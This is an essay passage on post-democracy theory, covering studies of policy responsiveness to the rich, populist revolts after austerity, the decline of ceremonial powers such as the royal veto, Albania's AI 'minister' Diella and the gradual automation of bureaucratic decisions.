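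Studies of single countries have reported larger gaps. In Germany, Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found that decisions between 1980 and 2013 followed the opinions of the rich but were unrelated to those of the poor or even went against them. Wouter Schakel reported a similar bias in the Netherlands, using nearly 300 proposals from 1979 to 2012, and Ruben Mathisen found one in Norway. A joint study with Persson and Jonas Pontusson added Sweden and found that policy favored the better-off in all four countries, under both left-wing and right-wing governments.

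Enns names Schakel's and Mathisen's studies among those that looked only at proposals with a preference gap, so Simpson's paradox may have distorted both. That makes the matching results from four egalitarian countries weaker confirmation than they would normally be, because repeating a method with a built-in error can produce the same wrong answer in every country.

Persson and Sundell's finding is less exposed to this problem because they studied how well policy matched opinion rather than slopes, but this also means they cannot show who caused the match. The slight edge they found for the rich is similar in size to the American one in open disagreements, so the best available evidence suggests that the rich do somewhat better in both Europe and the United States.

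### Scores for who really governs

Several organizations ask experts more directly whether elected officials are in charge. Freedom House gives each country up to 4 points on each of 25 questions. One question is whether the freely elected head of government and legislators determine the government's policies. In the 2025 edition, Ireland scored 97 out of 100 overall, the United States 84 and Hungary 65.

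A country whose elected officials decided nothing at all could lose only 4 points on that question. Under Freedom House's guidance, keeping to a treaty that a freely elected government ratified also does not normally count as improper outside influence, even when the treaty limits what later governments can do. The rule is reasonable for an organization that mainly wants to detect foreign domination, but it leaves out much of what concerned Mair. Ireland kept the best possible rating for political rights throughout its bailout.

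V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, has an elected officials index that measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether voters choose the legislature and the head of government, directly or through their representatives. In August 2015, Greece's government fully met this standard while it was clearing draft laws with its creditors. V-Dem also asks experts how far political power depends on wealth, which is closer to Crouch's concern. But their answers are judgments, which news coverage of oligarchy may influence. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have warned that growing pessimism among experts could look like a decline in democracy.

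The Bertelsmann Transformation Index, from a German foundation, has the most promising question. Experts rate elected representatives' "effective power to govern" from 1 to 10, and are told to look for groups that can veto the representatives' decisions, such as armies, landowners and business elites. But the index covers only developing countries and those that have recently moved towards democracy and a market economy, so it has no scores for the United States and western Europe, where Crouch thought post-democracy was emerging.

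All these questions work best when someone visibly overrules a government. An expert can notice a general who threatens a minister, but is much less likely to notice a tax that a finance minister never proposed for fear that investors would leave, or a promise that every party quietly dropped. A high score therefore shows that nobody has seized power from elected officials, but not that voters can get them to use that power.

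### Whether there was a peak

Post-democracy theory also depends on there having been an earlier period when ordinary people had more control. Crouch places this "moment of democracy" in the 1930s and 1940s.

Many people were shut out of politics during Crouch's democratic moment. Most Black Americans in the South could not vote in the 1930s. The Social Security Act of 1935, one of the period's great achievements, left out farm and domestic workers, who made up about two thirds of the Black workforce. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black residents registered to vote rose from about 7% just before the Voting Rights Act of 1965 to about 60% two years later. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. Britain and France governed many millions of colonial subjects who had no say in choosing the government in London or Paris.

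Even people who could vote may have had less control than Crouch supposed. In *Western Europe's Democratic Age* (2020), the historian Martin Conway describes a cautious postwar democracy, run largely by party leaders and officials who distrusted mass participation.

Crouch can reply that he was describing how much influence ordinary voters had, not how many people could vote. A unionized steelworker in 1950 may well have had more influence over wages and pensions than his grandson has today, even though his wife had little say in the union and his Black counterpart in Alabama could not vote. The number of people with political influence would then be plotted separately from how much influence each of them has. The number has clearly risen since 1950, but Crouch's theory requires the influence of each person to have fallen.

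Long-term data series disagree about whether public influence has declined. Alan Monroe compared American opinion with federal policy and found that policy matched majority opinion about 63% of the time between 1960 and 1979, but only 55% between 1980 and 1993. This is the best statistical support for a decline, but it measures agreement between opinion and policy rather than influence, and pollsters may have asked about different kinds of issue in the two periods.

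By contrast, Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw found that policy in the American states became more responsive to changes in public opinion between 1936 and 2014. They tracked opinion and policy over time, which measures responsiveness more directly than comparing different proposals does. However, state governments do not set interest rates or negotiate trade treaties, so they could have become more responsive while the federal government lost control of larger questions.

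Americans think they have lost influence. In 1964, 29% told the American National Election Studies that a few big interests ran the government for their own benefit, and by 2012 about 80% did. Some may have noticed a real change, but scandals, wars or better reporting can also make people more suspicious. The public was also more confident in 1964 even though the government still let southern states keep Black citizens from voting.

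No one has measured how responsive governments were to different income groups during the period Crouch considers democracy's peak. The longest version of Gilens's data starts in 1964, and the Dutch and German series start around 1980, when, in Crouch's account, the decline had already begun.

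## Populist revolt against government by experts

Several theorists of democratic decline argue that populism rises when people think a few big interests run the government and vote for someone who promises to take it back. By populism they mean a politics that sets an honest people against a corrupt elite. In their account, the main parties come to offer much the same policies, while treaties, courts and central banks settle many other questions. Voters who dislike the results cannot change them by switching between the main parties. Some stop voting, and others turn to parties that attack everyone who makes the decisions, including the official opposition.

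In *The Undemocratic Dilemma* (2018), Yascha Mounk uses the term "undemocratic liberal regimes" for countries that mostly respect rights and the rule of law but fail to turn popular preferences into policy. He expects distrust to deepen every year that this continues.

If this claim is right, the same hardship will cause more populist revolt where the main parties agree about it than where one of them proposes a way to relieve it. The claim is therefore narrower than the idea that unhappy people vote for populists.

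Mair wrote that conventional parties were all either governing or waiting to govern, so lasting opposition had to come from outside them, through protests, boycotts and social movements. He thought it too crude to blame politicians alone, so he did not take the populists' side.

The Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe put more weight on identity. In *On the Political* (2005), she argued that people need to belong to a "we" that opposes a "they". Left and right once filled these roles, and treated each other as adversaries with a right to exist. If the main parties meet in the centre, people look for a "we" in nation or religion, where opponents more easily become enemies. One of her examples was Austria, where the two largest parties governed together from 1987 to 2000 and the far-right Freedom Party grew from 5% of the vote in 1983 to 27% in 1999. In *For a Left Populism* (2018), Mouffe proposed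 a left-wing populism that would direct the same anger at concentrated wealth.

### Doing without parties

If a region can afford to modernize only one of its two hospitals, party government lets one party back the city hospital and another the rural one, and they bargain or take turns in office. A populist leader instead announces which hospital the people want, while a technocrat calculates which choice would save more lives. Both see little need for an opposition, because they regard anyone who objects as selfish or mistaken.

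In *Will vs. Reason*, Caramani (2017) argues that populists and technocrats both believe a society has one common interest, which can be found without parties bargaining over it. Populists look for it in the will of the people and technocrats in expert reasoning. Both therefore attack parties, populists for ignoring the public and technocrats for chasing every opinion poll and being unable to take necessary but unpopular decisions. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti, in *Populism and Technocracy*, similarly describe the two as complements. Both reject the idea that a policy is legitimate because it won a fair contest between partial views, and that the losers may try again.

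Politicians can also combine populism with appeals to expertise. Bickerton (2020) calls this "technopopulism" and gives the example of the Conservatives' 2019 slogan, "Get Brexit Done", which promised to carry out the people's will efficiently. Emmanuel Macron attacked the French political class in populist terms, then corrected Marine Le Pen's errors like a teacher in a televised debate. Italy's Five Star Movement treated every citizen as an expert whose knowledge the internet could pool. New Labour is the model technopopulist party, according to Damage's *The Age of Technopopulism?*. Bickerton said in Review of Democracy's *The New Logic of Democratic Politics* (2021) that the term describes how parties now compete, rather than a particular group of politicians. Technopopulism also differs from delegation, since elected politicians still make the decisions and change only how they justify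 them.

The concept is so broad that it covers nearly all politicians, since almost all of them promise to do what voters want and to do it well. Bickerton accepts that both appeals are old, but argues that they have become more prominent because the divide between left and right no longer gives politics much content. His examples show that populists often want different experts rather than none. During the pandemic, Donald Trump used his own experts and offered his own interpretations of the data.

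Not everyone who distrusts parties wants the people to decide. In *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, Caramani reports a survey of nine European democracies in which citizens with a technocratic outlook formed a separate group from those with a populist one. Frustration with the main parties could therefore increase support for government by experts as well as opposition to it.

### Spending cuts and protest votes

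The best evidence for the revolt theory comes from studies of austerity, because researchers can measure when and where governments cut spending. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, Fetzer (2019) examined the welfare cuts that Britain's Conservative-led government began in 2010. Over five years, district-level welfare spending per person fell by 23% after adjusting for inflation, with cuts ranging from 6% in some districts to 46% in others. Support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the EU, began to grow in the places most exposed to particular cuts once those cuts took effect. Fetzer estimated that austerity raised UKIP's vote share by 3.5 to 11.9 percentage points.

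He also followed individuals, using a survey of about 40,000 households. Some people lost benefits because officials judged that their social housing had a spare bedroom. People exposed to cuts like this became more likely to support UKIP and, as the theory predicts, to think that their vote made no difference and that public officials did not care.

Fetzer calculated that support for Leave in the 2016 referendum could have been at least six points lower without austerity. Leave won by 3.8 points, so Remain would probably have won. This part of the argument is less secure than the rest, because a Conservative who moved to UKIP after losing a benefit may have wanted to leave the EU all along. Fetzer called the link causal in a 2018 draft, but the published abstract refers to "a significant association".

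In *The Political Costs of Austerity* (2023), Ricardo Duque Gabriel, Mathias Klein and Ana Sofia Pessoa found a similar pattern in more than 200 European elections. A 1% cut in regional public spending raised the vote share of far-left and far-right parties by about three percentage points. Struggling regions may both spend less and vote for extreme parties, so the researchers did not simply compare regions. They studied national deficit-reduction programmes, using the fact that some regions' budgets follow national spending more closely than others.

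*Does Austerity Cause Polarization?*, by Hübscher, Sattler and Wagner, tests whether agreement between the main parties makes the reaction worse, which neither of the other two studies does. In its survey experiments on 8,800 people in Germany, Portugal, Spain and Britain, respondents were more likely to choose a smaller party or abstain when the main parties of left and right both proposed austerity than when one of them opposed it. This is the most direct support for the theory, although choosing between parties in a survey has no consequences for the respondent.

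The same researchers also analysed 166 elections in sixteen rich countries between 1980 and 2016. The median austerity package, worth 1.9% of national output, was associated with a gain of 1.3 percentage points for parties outside the mainstream and a rise of 0.6 points in abstention. A package worth 4.1% was associated with increases of 2.9 and 1.2 points respectively.

Small shifts like these can noticeably polarize a party system. Hübscher and colleagues measured polarization as √Σv(p − m)², where v is a party's vote share, p its left-right position, and m the vote-weighted average position. Suppose two main parties stand at 4 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 and win 45% each, while two radical parties at 1 and 9 win 5% each. Polarization is √2.5, or 1.58. If three points of the vote move from the main parties to the radical ones, it rises to 1.72, even though no party has changed its position.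 In the elections they studied, a large austerity package raised polarization by about 0.1, three to four times the usual increase between elections.

Austerity alone accounted for only about 4% of the variation in changes to non-mainstream parties' vote, so most of the revolt had other causes. The gains also went mainly to left-wing parties and parties outside the standard party families, which makes austerity a weak explanation for the rise of the radical right. Austerity's effect on approval also depends on the state of the economy. In *Austerity erodes the governments that impose it*, Heimberger and Matzner found that each 1% of output saved during a slump lowered a government's approval by about 2.1 points, but they found no clear drop during an upswing. If voters mainly resented having no choice, approval should have fallen in upswings too.

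None of these studies measures delegation to experts. Elected ministers chose the British welfare cuts, and no court or central bank ordered them. There is therefore much less evidence that voters rebel because decisions have passed to experts than that they rebel because austerity hurts them.

### The cultural explanation

Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argue in *Cultural Backlash* (2019) that populists owe their support more to changing values than to economic hardship. Since the 1970s, younger and better-educated people have become more liberal about religion, sex, race and national identity. Older and more conservative people, who once set the norms, now feel like strangers in their own country and vote for leaders who promise to restore it. In European surveys, social values predicted votes for authoritarian populists better than economic hardship did.

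This explains why immigration dominates so many populist campaigns, but it fits the timing of populist support and the age of populist voters poorly. Values change over decades, whereas UKIP's support rose in particular districts within a few years of particular cuts. In Germany's 2025 election, about a fifth of voters under 25 chose the AfD, compared with a tenth of those over 70. Armin Schäfer reanalysed Norris and Inglehart's survey data in 2022 and found that values differed less between generations than they had described, and that older people were no more likely to support these parties.

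Economic explanations fail in some countries. Poland elected the nationalist Law and Justice party in 2015 after more than twenty years of unbroken growth, and populists have done well in the Nordic countries despite their generous welfare states. Convergence between parties also poorly describes the United States in 2016. Republicans and Democrats disagreed about almost everything except trade and finance, and a populist won by taking over one of the two parties.

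Crouch's explanation draws on both economics and culture. He argues that class and religion gave people a political identity because their parents and grandparents had fought over who could vote. As memories of those struggles fade, nation is the strongest identity left. Writing in 2019, he used this to explain why Spain and Portugal, which became democracies only in the 1970s, had no large xenophobic parties despite harsh austerity. But Spain's Vox won 15% of the vote that November, and Portugal's Chega won 23% in 2025. Crouch could reply that class and religious identities have now faded in those countries too, but he never said how long that should take.

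### Taking decisions back

If populism corrects a loss of control, voters should be able to change more after populists win. Brexit is a good test because it moved decisions from the EU to Parliament. While Britain belonged to the EU, no British election could end the right of other EU citizens to live and work there. Since 2021, ministers have controlled all the immigration rules. At first, net migration rose above 900,000 a year, although the Conservatives had promised in 2019 to reduce it. They could no longer blame the EU, and both they and the Labour government that replaced them tightened the rules. By the year to June 2025, net migration was down to about 200,000. Voters had gained control over this policy, even though for several years they got the opposite of what most of them wanted.

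Regaining control can be expensive. Fetzer cites an estimate that the Brexit vote had cost Britain £19.3 billion in output by the end of 2017, slightly more than the welfare cuts were supposed to save each year.

In Poland, Law and Justice introduced a monthly payment of 500 zloty, then about €115, for every child after a family's first. It also cancelled the previous government's increase in the retirement age to 67. Turnout in parliamentary elections rose from 51% in 2015 to 74% in 2023, when the party lost office to opponents who had promised to keep the child payments. The old governing parties had considered the payments unaffordable, but by then no major party would abolish them.

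Poland's Law and Justice government also weakened the courts. In 2015 its allies kept three lawfully elected judges off the Constitutional Tribunal and installed their own choices. It later gave parliament control over the body that nominates other judges. Neither measure helped to pay for its child benefit. Choosing judges lets a government obstruct its successor after losing an election, whereas the successor is free to reverse a spending increase. Since 2023, Donald Tusk's government has struggled to undo the changes to the courts because the president can veto its laws.

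In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two thirds of the seats in 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution. Crouch notes that this let Orbán bring the courts under political control by legal means, whereas Poland's government had no such majority. Orbán lowered judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which forced out about a tenth of them at once. New electoral rules then helped Fidesz keep two thirds of the seats in 2014 with 45% of the vote.

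Orbán also took more control of monetary policy in 2013 by making his economy minister, György Matolcsy, governor of the central bank. The bank cut interest rates to record lows without the surge in prices that followed Turkey's experiment, partly because inflation was low across Europe. When Hungarian inflation passed 20% in 2022, Matolcsy publicly blamed the government's price controls, which suggests that even a governor chosen for his loyalty may come to defend the institution he runs.

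In *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023) examined about 1,500 leaders in 60 countries since 1900 and identified 51 who clearly campaigned as the people's champion against the elite. They compared each country with a combination of others whose economies had previously followed a similar path. After fifteen years, output per person was 10% lower than in the comparison, a loss of about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. Courts and other checks on the government typically weakened as well.

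Populists often come to power when a country is already in trouble, and no comparison can fully account for that. The average also covers very different governments. Poland's economy, for example, grew quickly under Law and Justice. But the result makes it hard to argue that populists usually govern in the people's economic interest. Weaker checks on power also make it harder for voters to remove populists who don't.

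### Crouch's revision

In 2003, Crouch saw xenophobic populism as one of the forces that could still disturb the elite. By 2016, he told Carrigan that movements built on excluding people are poorly suited to advancing democracy. In his 2020 preface, Crouch admitted that he had paid too much attention to moments when citizens take control of the agenda, and too little to the institutions that protect democracy the rest of the time. He now thought xenophobic populism intensified post-democracy. Rich backers can use social media to make one message look like the spontaneous opinion of thousands, and hostility to foreigners deflects anger from the wealthy at home.

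Crouch still welcomes populists when they first arrive, comparing them to rude guests who burst into a polite conversation. He objects to those who stay but refuse to accept limits. In November 2016 the *Daily Mail* called three judges "enemies of the people" for ruling that Parliament must have a vote before Britain began to leave the EU. Crouch argues that a vote on one day cannot end the argument, because people must be able to change their minds.

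In the revision, he counts courts, statistical agencies and independent central banks among the institutions that guard against abuse of power. But central banks also take decisions away from voters, so he needs a way to distinguish institutions that protect democratic choice from those that replace it. One test is whether an institution keeps the next election meaningful or settles a question regardless of who wins. Honest statistics help voters judge any government. A central bank's control of interest rates may be wise, but it fails this test and has to be justified on other grounds.

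Courts can overreach when they try to protect elections. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election after a little-known nationalist, Călin Georgescu, had won the first round. It cited intelligence reports of a covert online campaign in his favor, and the authorities later barred him from the rerun. Voters could not easily check whether the reports were right, so they had little means of knowing whether the judges had protected them from manipulation or unelected officials had overruled millions of people on false grounds.

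### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Recent elections show populists gaining more reliably in opposition than in government.

| Election | Party or candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, February 2025 | AfD, in opposition | Doubled its vote to 21% and came second |
| Romania, May 2025 | George Simion, in opposition | Lost the presidential rerun with 46% |
| Portugal, May 2025 | Chega, in opposition | Won 60 seats and overtook the Socialists |
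| Poland, June 2025 | Karol Nawrocki, backed by Law and Justice | Won the presidency with 51% |
| Czech Republic, October 2025 | Andrej Babiš's ANO, in opposition | Came first and returned to government |
| Netherlands, October 2025 | Party for Freedom, in government until June | Fell from 37 seats to 26 |
| Hungary, April 2026 | Fidesz, in government | Lost power after sixteen years |

In the United States, Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey in November 2025, while Trump's party held the presidency and Congress. Voters seem to judge populists in office much as they judge other politicians, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that populism is a lasting rejection of the whole political class.

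In the Dutch election, the radical right kept its overall strength. The Party for Freedom lost 11 seats, but two smaller radical-right parties gained 12, so the three together went from 41 of the 150 seats to 42. Canadians, by contrast, turned to an expert. Mark Carney, who had run the central banks of both Canada and England and had never held elected office, led the Liberals to victory in April 2025 as Trump threatened the country with tariffs and annexation.

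Hungary's election shows that voters can still remove a government that has bent the rules in its own favor. Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, won more than two thirds of the seats for his Tisza party, helped by an electoral system that Viktor Orbán had designed to magnify the winner's majority. Tisza can therefore restore the courts' independence without other parties' votes, but it could also use its majority to fill the courts with its own supporters.

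## Offices that keep the ceremony and lose the power

Orbán in Hungary and Law and Justice in Poland fought for control of the courts because judges still had power. Other offices keep their titles and ceremonies long after someone else has started making their decisions. Bagehot's *The English Constitution* (1867) is the classic account of how this happens.

Bagehot divided old constitutions into dignified parts, which "excite and preserve the reverence of the population", and efficient parts, which do the governing. He thought the dignified parts were useful because they "raise the army, though they do not win the battle". By this he meant that a government has to win people's loyalty before it can use it.

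In Britain, Queen Victoria was the most dignified part of the constitution. Bagehot thought most people found a royal wedding easier to follow than the workings of an assembly, and that they felt a religious duty to obey the Queen. The efficient part was the cabinet, a committee that the House of Commons in effect chose to run the country. The monarchy acted as a "disguise" that let the real rulers change without most people noticing.

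This argument rests on a low opinion of ordinary people. Bagehot invited anyone who doubted him to try an idea on the housemaid. The American legal scholar Michael Glennon (2014), in *National Security and Double Government*, thinks that few Britons believed Victoria governed, and that 658 members of parliament could hardly have kept the truth from them. People may also defer to a ceremony while knowing that it decides nothing.

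The disguise Bagehot described hid a transfer of power from a hereditary monarch to an elected house, although only about one man in five could vote in that house's elections when Bagehot was writing. Whether a purely ceremonial office is evidence of lost popular control therefore depends on who now holds its former powers.

### How the royal veto died

A bill that has passed both houses of the British Parliament still needs the monarch's assent to become law. In a speech included in *Proceedings in Parliament (1909-32)*, the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, said that Elizabeth I had refused 48 of 91 bills in a single session. Monarchs found it harder to refuse bills once they needed regular taxes. In 1693, William III rejected a bill for more frequent elections, but Parliament was paying for his war with France, and he accepted a similar bill the next year.

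It also became customary for monarchs to act on ministers' advice. According to Craig (2019), in *Could the Government Advise the Queen to Refuse Royal Assent*, Queen Anne did so in March 1708 when she refused a bill to re-establish a militia in Scotland. A French fleet was then taking her exiled half-brother to Scotland to claim the throne. The Globalist argues that she was helping Parliament reverse a decision it already regretted. No monarch has refused a bill of the British Parliament since.

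An unused veto can still be powerful if ministers abandon bills they expect the monarch to refuse. In 1801 George III said he would treat anyone who proposed admitting Catholics to Parliament as a personal enemy, and William Pitt resigned as prime minister. George IV tried to block the same reform in 1829, and his ministers resigned too. He could find nobody else to form a government, so he took them back that evening and later signed the bill. His retreat is better evidence of the veto's decline than the fact that no monarch has refused a bill since 1708.

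In 1909 Asquith told the Commons that the Crown's legal right to refuse a bill was as unquestionable as in Elizabeth I's time, but that a minister who advised using it would deserve impeachment. The following year he called the veto "literally as dead as Queen Anne". But in 1911 Parliament took away the House of Lords' power to block most bills permanently, so opponents of Irish self-government turned to the King. By September 1913 Asquith had sent George V a memorandum on a constitutional monarch's role in legislation, according to a letter held by the Churchill Archives Centre. *The Henson Journals*, the diary of a senior clergyman, recounts a conversation in which the King said that if he vetoed the Irish bill he could never visit Ireland. The King came close to refusing assent, Craig writes, but ministers talked him out of it.

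Craig was writing in January 2019, when it looked as if MPs might pass a bill on Brexit against the government's wishes. He thought ministers could probably advise the Queen to refuse it, and that she should follow their advice because they would answer to Parliament for it. Other scholars thought that a vote of both houses should prevail. In April and September that year, MPs passed two bills that the government opposed, to prevent Britain from leaving the EU without a deal, and the Queen signed both.

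Every signature strengthens the expectation that the monarch will sign the next bill, which makes refusal more shocking and therefore riskier. The veto can keep weakening without any change in the law.

### The cabinet and the security agencies

Bagehot expected old institutions to lose their power while they still looked strong. In his introduction to a 1963 edition of Bagehot's book, the Labour politician Richard Crossman argued that the cabinet had joined the monarchy among the dignified parts of the constitution, because the prime minister now controlled a disciplined party and a centralized civil service. Ministers could still meet every week, but often to hear what a few of them had already decided. In January 1947, for example, Clement Attlee and five other ministers decided in secret, without discussion in full cabinet, to build an atomic bomb.

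The political scientist George Jones objected in 1965 that a prime minister is only as strong as his colleagues let him be. Crossman was in the cabinet that refused in June 1969 to back Harold Wilson's plan to penalize unofficial strikes, and Wilson gave it up. Margaret Thatcher resigned in 1990 after most of her cabinet told her, one by one, that she would lose a leadership contest. Boris Johnson resigned in 2022 after dozens of ministers quit. Crossman was probably right that cabinets make fewer decisions together than they used to, but ministers stop or remove prime ministers often enough to preserve their power to do so.

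Glennon makes the bolder claim that the president, Congress and the courts have become the dignified part of American government in national security, while several hundred officials at the top of the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies make most of the key decisions. Many of these officials stay when presidents change, as Robert Gates did at the Defense Department. Glennon wanted to explain why Barack Obama, who had criticized George W. Bush's security policies as a senator, kept most of them as president. Obama's government continued to hold terrorism suspects without trial, expanded some surveillance, and launched six times as many drone strikes in Pakistan as Bush's had.

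Glennon thinks these officials are responding to incentives, not plotting. An official who ends a surveillance programme, for example, will be blamed if an attack follows, but few people will ever hear about a programme that continues unnecessarily.

*Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government*, published by the University of Virginia's law school, calls the theory "only partly correct", because the White House led policy on Iran, Israel and Cuba. Some of Glennon's own evidence also counts against the theory. Obama ended torture, as Glennon acknowledges, and a sixfold increase in drone strikes is weak evidence that a president cannot change anything. Obama also ordered the closure of the prison at Guantánamo Bay, but Congress, an elected body, stopped him from moving the prisoners to the United States. Continuity between presidents does not show who caused it. A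 new president may change his mind after reading the intelligence reports, or may fear how voters would react to an attack.

Glennon later said that the image of harmony between elected officials and the security agencies had collapsed in the Trump years, according to the Cato Institute's *National Security and the Image of Public Harmony*. In early 2025 Trump dismissed the country's top military officer and the head of the National Security Agency. The president still had the legal power to remove such officials, whatever influence they had built up, and he was willing to use it.

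### Bringing a ceremonial power back

To revive a ceremonial power, someone needs the legal right to use it, the will to do so, enough knowledge to use it effectively, and other people who will accept the result. Australia's governor-general, Sir John Kerr, had all four on 11 November 1975, though partly by luck.

Australia's governor-general represents the Crown and normally follows the prime minister's advice. In late 1975, the opposition used its strength in the Senate to hold up the money that Gough Whitlam's Labor government needed to keep running. The governor-general, Sir John Kerr, dismissed Whitlam and appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, as prime minister on condition that he get the money passed and call an election.

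Twomey, in *Parliament, the Executive and ViceRegal Reserve Powers*, stresses how easily Kerr's dismissal of Whitlam could have failed. If Labor senators had delayed the government's funding, Kerr could not have dissolved parliament without causing the financial crisis he was trying to prevent. The House of Representatives could have kept sitting and demanded Whitlam's return. A young Senate official, Harry Evans, had bet a colleague that Kerr would not take the risk. But Whitlam went home to lunch without telling his senators that he had been dismissed, and they helped pass the funding for Fraser. The House then voted no confidence in Fraser, but Kerr dissolved parliament that afternoon. Fraser won the December election in a landslide.

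The British case of 2019 is less straightforward, because the Queen, the prime minister and the Supreme Court all had a part in the same power. Suspending, or proroguing, Parliament is legally an act of the monarch, and had long been a routine break of a week or two between sessions. In August, Prime Minister Boris Johnson advised the Queen to suspend Parliament for five weeks shortly before the Brexit deadline, and she agreed, as convention required. On 24 September the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the suspension was unlawful because it prevented Parliament from doing its job and had no reasonable justification. MPs returned the next day.

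Johnson had used a formality for political ends, and the Supreme Court had claimed the right to stop him. That right was disputed. England's High Court had dismissed the case as a political matter, and the legal philosopher John Finnis later argued that the Supreme Court's judgment was unconstitutional.

| What revival requires | Kerr in 1975 | The Supreme Court in 2019 | A monarch who wanted to veto a bill today |
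|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Clear in the constitution's text | Disputed until the Court ruled | Clear |
| A person willing to act | Kerr, who hid his intentions from Whitlam | All eleven judges | None in more than 300 years, though George V wavered |
| Knowledge | Legal advice from the chief justice, but an incomplete plan for the Senate | Three days of argument from experienced lawyers | The procedure is simple, but the palace does not have departments to assess a bill |
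| Acceptance | Officials obeyed, and voters elected Fraser | The government objected but complied | Unlikely unless ministers had advised the veto |

Acceptance seems to matter most, because it can make up for a doubtful title, as it did for the judges, and the monarch's clear title gives her or him very little without it. Acceptance also affects what happens after a power is used. Kerr faced hostile crowds for the rest of his time in office and left early, and no governor-general has dismissed an Australian prime minister since. Parliament can also settle the matter by law, as the British Parliament did in 2022 when it returned the power to call early elections to the monarch, who uses it at the prime minister's request, and barred the courts from reviewing its use.

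Twomey argues that such powers should be judged by whether their use supports representative and responsible government, not sorted into fixed lists. In Tuvalu in 2013, a government that had lost its majority refused to let parliament meet, so the governor-general summoned it himself. The prime minister asked the Queen to dismiss the governor-general, but the governor-general dismissed him first, and parliament then voted no confidence in the fallen government. An unelected official had used a ceremonial power to restore elected members' ability to vote. Kerr's case is harder to judge by this standard, because he removed a government that had a majority in the lower house but let voters choose its replacement within five weeks.

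### Albania's software minister

In September 2025, Albania reversed the usual pattern by giving software a minister's title while people kept the power to decide. Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced Diella, which appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress, as the minister for public procurement and promised that it would make government contracts free of corruption. The software began as a chatbot that Albania's information-society agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human still held the legal authority.

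Diella's best-documented work is clerical, and most of it came before the appointment. As an assistant on the government's online portal, it had helped issue about 36,600 documents, by the government's count. After the appointment, it addressed parliament by video. In October 2025, Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament. There is little public evidence that it has decided who wins a contract. A year after the appointment, Rama told the United Nations that his government had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

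By then, the agency that built Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig public contracts, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls the virtual minister a smokescreen for embezzlement. The investigation does not prove that, but it shows why an incorruptible minister would not be enough to prevent corruption. If an official wrote a road contract that required bidders to already own a machine that only one local company has, software that scored every bid by the rules would still choose that company.

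Bagehot would probably have doubted that Diella could win much reverence. He ridiculed a French plan of 1799 to create a "grand elector" with great pomp and almost nothing to do, because such an office was "too novel and artificial" to inspire awe. Rama was relying instead on a newer belief, that a machine has no relatives to favor and takes no bribes.

Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions. To answer that, citizens would need to know who writes the requirements for each contract, who sets the scoring rules and who can overrule the result. They cannot learn any of this from Diella's title. If officials did start letting the software pick the winners, its title and on-screen face would stay the same, and the public might not notice.

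## When automated systems make the decisions

Software can also gain power without a title like Diella's. It can gradually take over an official's work while the official keeps the title. This is easy to drift into because nobody has to change the law that makes the official responsible.

### How a decision moves

An application for housing benefit could pass to software in four stages.

| Stage | What the software does | What the official does |
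|---|---|---|
| Informs | Collects the applicant's income records and the relevant rules | Weighs them and writes the decision |
| Drafts | Writes a decision letter | Edits the letter |
| Recommends | Proposes a refusal, with reasons | Accepts or rejects the proposal |
| Decides unless overruled | Sends the refusal | Looks at the case only if someone objects |

Each stage of automation saves time and gives the official less reason to study the file. Once the software makes recommendations, an official who disagrees may have to explain why, while one who agrees can move on to the next case.

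*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes a similar change in Dutch student grants between the 1960s and the 1990s. At first, officials knew many of the students and had wide discretion. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

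The first computers only stored records and printed decision letters. But standard letters required standard categories of decision, which required standard information about each student. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for every application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, the officials were replaced by clerks who typed the forms into the computer. Later, students began to enter their own details, and the clerks' jobs started to disappear too.

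Until 1990, a Dutch police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider the circumstances of a speeding offence. Under the new system, cameras photographed number plates and a central agency sent out fixed fines without human involvement. Drivers who could prove that a road sign had been missing no longer got a reduction.

No parliament had voted to give girls smaller grants because they could sew, so software that applied the law uniformly may have increased popular control in that respect. But the software's designers had to turn vague legal terms into exact instructions, which meant making policy themselves. A court rejected their interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses. Politicians had approved the new regulations and paid for the computers, but Bovens and Zouridis found that they never explicitly debated whether the overall change was desirable.

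Bovens and Zouridis used the term "system-level bureaucracy" for automated administration in which system designers replace the officials who once handled individual cases. They expected it mainly where a law consists of if-then rules. Zouridis et al. later applied the idea to inspectorates and regulators. Language models can extend automation further because they can offer an answer where a law requires a judgment, such as whether a landlord acted reasonably.

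### What governments use AI for

Some current projects are at the stage where the system informs a person's decision. In May 2026 the nonprofit Code for America announced that it was developing a tool with Anthropic to help American caseworkers interpret the rules for food aid, according to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026).

The British government has built a tool called Consult that sorts replies to public consultations into themes. In its first live trial, in 2025, Consult sorted more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Officials checked its work by hand, and the government reported that the differences between their sorting and Consult's hardly affected the results. The government estimated that Consult could save officials 75,000 days of work a year. They would save that time by reading less, so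 an unusual objection that fits none of the themes might never reach a minister.

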